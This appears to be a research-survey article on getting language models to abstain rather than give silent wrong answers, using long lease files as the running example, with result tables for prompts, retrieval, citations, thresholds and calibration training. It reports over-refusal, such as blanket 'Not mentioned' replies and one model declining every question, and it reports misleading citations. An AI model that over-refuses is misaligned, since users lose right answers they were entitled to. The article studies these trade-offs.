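In one quiz, with the planted facts clustered near the middle, GPT-5 mini scored 0% on facts, 0% on inferences and 100% on missing information. A model that wrote "Not mentioned" 30 times would get the same scores. Each prompt contained a whole quiz, so a few blanket refusals could have produced much of the average loss. Asking one question at a time might make the loss smaller.

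An instruction can also have no effect. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) removed one necessary example from linguistic puzzles and told three models to abstain if the context was insufficient. They almost never did. The GPT model abstained on one puzzle, but it had also abstained on the complete version of that puzzle.

### Announcing rewards

In *I-CALM* (April 2026), Zong, Li and colleagues tried a more elaborate prompt. They told the model it would get one point for a right answer, minus one for a wrong answer and 0.4 for "I don't know". They also asked it to state its confidence and gave it five principles, such as making no assumptions without evidence. The announced points do not change the model's weights. The table shows the rounded results that the published rates imply for 100 short factual questions.

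| Model | Prompt | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Ordinary | 45 | 52 | 3 |
| | "I don't know" allowed | 23 | 6 | 71 |
| | I-CALM | 36 | 20 | 44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Ordinary | 56 | 44 | 0 |
| | "I don't know" allowed | 48 | 23 | 30 |
| | I-CALM | 48 | 23 | 29 |
| Llama 3 8B | Ordinary | 31 | 66 | 4 |
| | "I don't know" allowed | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| | I-CALM | 22 | 23 | 55 |

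I-CALM was most useful with Llama, which stopped answering almost entirely when the prompt simply allowed "I don't know". With Gemini, it made hardly any difference compared with that simpler prompt. With GPT-5 mini, it kept 13 more right answers than the simpler prompt but also 14 more wrong ones, so the better choice depends on how harmful an error is. Withholding GPT-5 mini's least confident answers left 38 right and 18 wrong, slightly better than I-CALM at the same coverage.

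Models do not respond to the announced points as a calculation would predict. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and abstaining earns 0.4, a model should answer when it is more than 70% confident. Raising the penalty to 100 should move that threshold above 99%, but in a version of the prompt without the principles, about 42% of GPT-5 mini's answers were wrong with either penalty. Raising the reward for abstaining to 40 should stop the model from answering, since a right answer earns only 1 point. It still gave 68% of the right answers it was capable of, and 29% of its answers were wrong. The models tested in RiskEval were similarly unresponsive to penalties. A developer therefore has to find suitable rewards by trial.

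Zong and colleagues also have a good way of counting the correct answers lost to abstention. After each abstention, they ask the model for its best guess. With I-CALM, GPT-5 mini declined 64% of the questions it would have got wrong and 19% of those it would have got right. The same follow-up question would work with lease files, though the published results come from questions without documents.

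### Giving the model less to read

The next remedy is to remove text before asking the question. It is safest to delete only material that is certainly irrelevant, and doing so recovered most of Gemma's lost accuracy in the padding experiment by Rodionov and colleagues. With a real file, however, someone has to decide what is irrelevant.

Retrieval software selects passages by their similarity to the question, and it can leave out part of the evidence. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, searched 609 news articles for evidence to answer questions that each needed two to four facts. The ten top-ranked passages contained at least one of the needed facts for 82% of the questions, but contained every needed fact for only 19%.

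Missing evidence leads models to decline answerable questions. In a second test, models answered questions about individual papers from a set of 11 scientific papers, using either the full text or a few retrieved paragraphs. They declined 13% to 18% of the answerable questions with the full text and 24% to 40% with retrieval. Overall scores were about equal because some questions had no answer, and the extra refusals were correct on those. There were only 38 answerable questions, so the exact percentages are uncertain. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) found a smaller difference between full text and retrieval. On questions about facts scattered through long documents, three models scored 2.5 to 4.1 points higher with the full text, and the confidence intervals overlapped.

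Retrieval can also keep the passages most likely to mislead a model. *CLADE* (2026) compared pages that did not address a question with pages that gave only the broader category of the answer, such as the family a disease belongs to. Across three small models, adding a page that did not address the question raised abstention by 28.5 points over no page, while adding a category page raised it by 14.7. Wrong guesses accounted for much of the difference. Similarly, a search for Unit 12's notice period would tend to return notice clauses for other units.

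Reorganising the text is no substitute for shortening it. In ClinTraceBench, Wang and colleagues also gave models the patient's history as a structured timeline, and the models answered even more unanswerable questions than with the full conversation.

### Asking for the supporting passage

A user can instead leave the file intact and ask for the evidence along with the answer. Banerjee and colleagues gave models texts of 10,000 to 1 million characters and required them to return line numbers before the answer. On a difficult search task, this raised the accuracy of the Claude Sonnet and Gemini models by 9 to 19 points in texts of 300,000 to 900,000 characters. GLM-5.2 gained up to 16 points, and gpt-oss-120b gained nothing. On an easier task, accuracy was already near 100% and did not change.

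Finding the evidence first may have helped, but the prompt that required citations also included numbered lines, an instruction to use only the supplied text and the option to reply "NA" if the text had no answer. The experiment can't show how much each change contributed.

Whether a citation exposes a silent error depends on what the cited line contains and whether anyone opens it.

| Reply | Cited line | What a reader who opens it learns |
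|---|---|---|
| "Three months, line 5,120" | Notice clause for Unit 21 | The answer is about the wrong unit |
| "Three months, line 7,804" | Old email about Unit 12 | The answer appears to be correct, although the lease says six months |
| "Six months, line 2,310" | Clause in Unit 12's lease, which a later amendment changes to nine months | The answer appears to be correct, because the citation omits the amendment |

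The first citation exposes the error, which a simple program could also catch by checking whether the cited line mentions Unit 12. The other two citations make a wrong answer look verified, and only a search for other relevant passages would reveal the problem.

Incomplete citations are common in some models. When two facts supported an answer, GPT-4o cited the main one 71% of the time and the second 21% of the time. The figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 were 65% and 21%, while GPT-5 cited each fact at least 95% of the time. An answer with a faulty citation can still be correct. In the same setting, gpt-oss-120b answered 28% of the questions correctly but gave both the right answer and the right lines for only 8% of all questions. Rejecting every answer with a faulty citation would have discarded most of that model's correct answers.

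### Withholding answers below a threshold

A developer can also let the model answer everything and withhold the least certain answers. This is called selective answering. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, describe a method, published in July, that limits the error rate among the answers that get through. With stated confidence as the signal, it works like this:

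1. Run the model on questions with known answers. Record its confidence in each answer and whether the answer is right.
2. Choose the highest acceptable error rate among accepted answers, α, and the acceptable chance of exceeding it, δ.
3. List K possible cutoffs before looking at the results.
4. For each cutoff, count the accepted answers, n, and the wrong ones among them, w. Compute an upper bound on the true error rate.
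5. Use the lowest cutoff whose bound is no more than α. If none qualifies, the model can't meet the target with this signal.
6. In use, withhold every answer below the cutoff.

The bound is necessary because a low error rate in a small sample may be luck. The simpler of the two bounds is

w/n + √(ln(K/δ) / 2n)

The other, the Clopper–Pearson bound, is the error rate at which the probability of w or fewer errors among n answers is δ/K. It is usually tighter.

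Dong and Shinnou tested the method on seven small models, using disagreement among ten sampled answers as the signal. On trivia questions with a 10% target and the Clopper–Pearson bound, Llama 3.1 8B's error rate fell from 11.5% to 9.0%, and it lost about 3 right answers per 100 questions. Qwen2.5 3B's error rate fell from 16.3% to 8.6%, but it lost about 36 right answers per 100 questions because its signal was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

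The proof covers a list of cutoffs fixed in advance, with δ divided among them. It does not strictly cover the experiments, which tried every observed score as a cutoff without dividing δ. Under the proof, a run that finds no cutoff also counts as a success. With a 5% target on common-sense questions, only 14 of 100 runs for Vicuna 13B found a cutoff, and the average error rate in those 14 runs was 5.5%. A cutoff that barely qualifies is therefore best confirmed on new questions.

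### Refitting the threshold by length

The guarantee assumes that future questions resemble the ones used to set the threshold. Longer files can break this assumption even if the questions are the same. Suppose a tester asks 1,000 questions about leases, first in files of 8,000 tokens and then in files of 128,000. Accuracy falls from 90% to 78%, but the model states higher confidence. The target is an error rate of 5%, with δ also at 5% and four possible cutoffs. These invented results show wrong answers out of accepted answers, with the Clopper–Pearson bound:

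| Lowest accepted confidence | 8,000 tokens: wrong / accepted | Upper bound | 128,000 tokens: wrong / accepted | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 / 200 | 3.1% | 3 / 250 | 3.8% |
| 95% | 4 / 400 | 2.8% | 38 / 500 | 10.7% |
| 90% | 15 / 600 | 4.3% | 84 / 700 | 15.0% |
| 80% | 30 / 750 | 5.9% | 136 / 850 | 19.0% |

On the short files, the method selects the 90% cutoff. If the company keeps that cutoff for the long files, 12% of accepted answers are wrong, and silent errors rise from 15 to 84. Coverage also rises, from 60% to 70%, so anyone who monitors only coverage would think the system had improved.

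Refitting on the long files selects the 99% cutoff, which lets through 247 right answers and 3 wrong ones. It prevents 81 more silent errors than the old cutoff but withholds 369 more right answers. If that withholds too many right answers, the company needs a signal that better separates right answers from wrong ones, or it must accept a higher error rate.

Setting the threshold on a mix of short and long files can still leave a high error rate in the long ones. With 900 short files and 100 long ones in the same proportions, the method would set the threshold at 95%. Only about 7 of the 410 accepted answers would be wrong, but the error rate in the long files would still be 7.6%.

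To refit by length, the tester divides files into bands, such as up to 16,000 tokens, up to 64,000 and up to 200,000, and sets a separate cutoff for each. If errors increase with length, testing at the long end of each band is safer. In use, the software counts a file's tokens and applies the cutoff for its band, or sends the file to a person if it is longer than any tested. With the settings above, a band needs at least 86 accepted answers to meet the 5% target, even if all of them are right. If the guarantee should hold for all the bands at once, the tester also divides δ by the number of bands. A new model, prompt or mix of distractors requires another fit.

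This procedure follows from the assumption in the proof. Dong and Shinnou did not test it on long files.

### Trying to change the model's mind

A threshold works better with a better confidence score. *CaliDist*, published in June 2026, improves the score by checking whether a misleading suggestion changes the answer. Suppose a model says "six months" with 95% confidence. The software asks again twice, adding a claim that the answer is three months and then a claim that it is one month. It computes two quantities:

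- Instability is the average, over the added claims, of the model's confidence in its new answer, with zero for each claim that did not change the answer.
- Shift is the difference between the original confidence and the average confidence after the claims.

The raw score is (1 − instability) / shift. If the first claim changes the answer to "three months" with 90% confidence, and the second leaves it at "six months" with 80% confidence, instability is 0.45, shift is 0.10 and the score is 5.5. If neither claim changes the answer and confidence falls only to 94% and 92%, the score is 50. The software rescales the scores and converts each to a factor between 0 and 1 using a curve fitted on 200 labelled examples. It then multiplies the original confidence by that factor.

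Across six models and seven sets of questions, average ECE fell from 23% to 7%. Since the method can only lower confidence, some of this improvement could come from making overconfident models less confident about everything. But on four sets of questions, Qwen3 8B's AUROC also rose, from 0.54–0.70 to 0.64–0.78, so the method also helped separate right answers from wrong ones. On a test of contract clauses, the method lowered the ECE of Llama 3.1 8B's stated confidence from 30% to 5%.

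The method did little to improve the calibration of the two closed models' stated confidence. GPT-4o mini's average ECE was 11.9% before and between 10.9% and 12.2% after, depending on how the software worded the claims, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's hardly changed. The formula may partly explain this. Models often repeat the same confidence number, which makes the shift zero and the raw score enormous, and rescaling then compresses nearly all the other scores into a narrow range.

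CaliDist never changes an answer, so it discards no right answers until someone applies a threshold, whereas the two-pass conflict checks that Setiawan tested discarded many. However, CaliDist requires the model to read the input more than once, and someone has to supply plausible wrong answers. In the example, three passes over a 200,000-token lease file use 600,000 input tokens.

### Training the model to signal doubt

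Training takes the most resources and requires access to the model's weights. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (April 2026), Guo, Gu and colleagues compared a confidence level stated after the answer with a marker that the model writes during its reasoning whenever it is unsure of a fact.

The model states a confidence p and receives a reward of 2p − p² if its answer is right and −p² if it is wrong. If the answer has a probability q of being right, the expected reward is 2pq − p², which is highest when p equals q, so the model does best by reporting its actual chance of being right. On five sets of factual questions, this training lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) of a Llama 8B model from 0.38 to 0.05 and raised accuracy slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. The share of wrong answers with more than 70% confidence fell from 89% to 4%. The share remaining just above 50%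 is less clear because the paper's tables give both 35% and 3.5%.

For the marker, a right answer earns 5 points without it and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer earns 0 with it and −2 without it. Under these rewards, the model should leave out the marker only if it is more than 57% confident. After training, 100 answers from Llama 3.1 8B to held-out trivia questions divided as follows:

| | Marked as uncertain | Not marked |
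|---|---|---|
| Right | 19.2 | 27.9 |
| Wrong | 38.5 | 14.4 |

The marker appeared on 73% of the wrong answers, but 14.4% of all answers were still silent errors. About a third of the unmarked answers were wrong. A system that withheld every marked answer would also withhold 41% of the right ones. In a Qwen model trained the same way, 15.8% of all answers were silent errors.

The published rates imply that about 43% of the original model's replies were unmarked and wrong, so training removed roughly two thirds of them. But some of those replies may have had no usable answer. In a related test, only 59% of the original model's replies ended with an answer line, compared with nearly all after training. Unmarked right answers stayed at about 27 or 28 per 100, so all the gain in accuracy was in answers the model marked as uncertain.

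Stated confidence and the marker suit different uses. Stated confidence comes with the final answer, so users can see it and developers can set a threshold on it. The marker appears while the model is still reasoning, when software can pause and search for the missing fact. When stated confidence triggered the searches, 41.6% of answers were correct, with searches on 48% of questions. When the marker triggered them, 40.9% were correct, with searches on 61%.

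Guo and colleagues trained the marker on prompts of at most 1,024 tokens, so the results do not show how either signal behaves in a 300-page file. *Compression-Aware Abstention* (2026) provides some evidence that trained caution can carry over to longer texts. Some software saves memory by discarding part of what a model has stored about its context, and the discarded part may contain the evidence needed for an answer. The researchers trained a small add-on to decline to answer when that happened. It lowered the rate of invented answers by 36 to 43 percentage points at every length up to 16,000 tokens, four times the longest training text. When the researchers held the amount of stored text equal, the add-on's decisions depended on which half remained, so it was not simply declining whenever the text was short.

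Other trained judgements transfer poorly to new datasets. In *You Only Pass Once*, Luo, He and colleagues (2026) averaged a model's activations separately for texts with and without an answer, and used the difference between the averages to decide when to abstain. On new datasets, accuracy fell by less than 3 points from 83%. When they trained the same judgement into the model's weights, accuracy fell by 22 points and was lower than when they asked the model whether the text was sufficient. Fine-tuning on noisy passages or padded inputs has also had mixed results, so developers should test any trained signal on unfamiliar documents and at every input length they use.

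### Judging a claimed improvement

A developer who claims that a model now flags more of its failures should be able to supply the results of these steps:

1. Run the old and new versions on the same questions, at every length that users will need. Include files without the answer and files with distractors.
2. For each length, report silent errors and false abstentions together, as counts per 100 questions.
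3. After each abstention, ask for a best guess, and count how many right answers the new version withheld.
4. Compare the new version with the old one after withholding the old version's least confident answers until both have the same coverage. If the old version then makes no more silent errors, the remedy has only made the model more cautious.
5. Weigh the errors prevented against the answers lost. If a remedy prevents 5 silent errors and loses 20 right answers per 100 questions, each error prevented costs four extra searches. That is a good trade when an error costs three months' rent and a search takes a few minutes, but a poor one when the errors are harmless.
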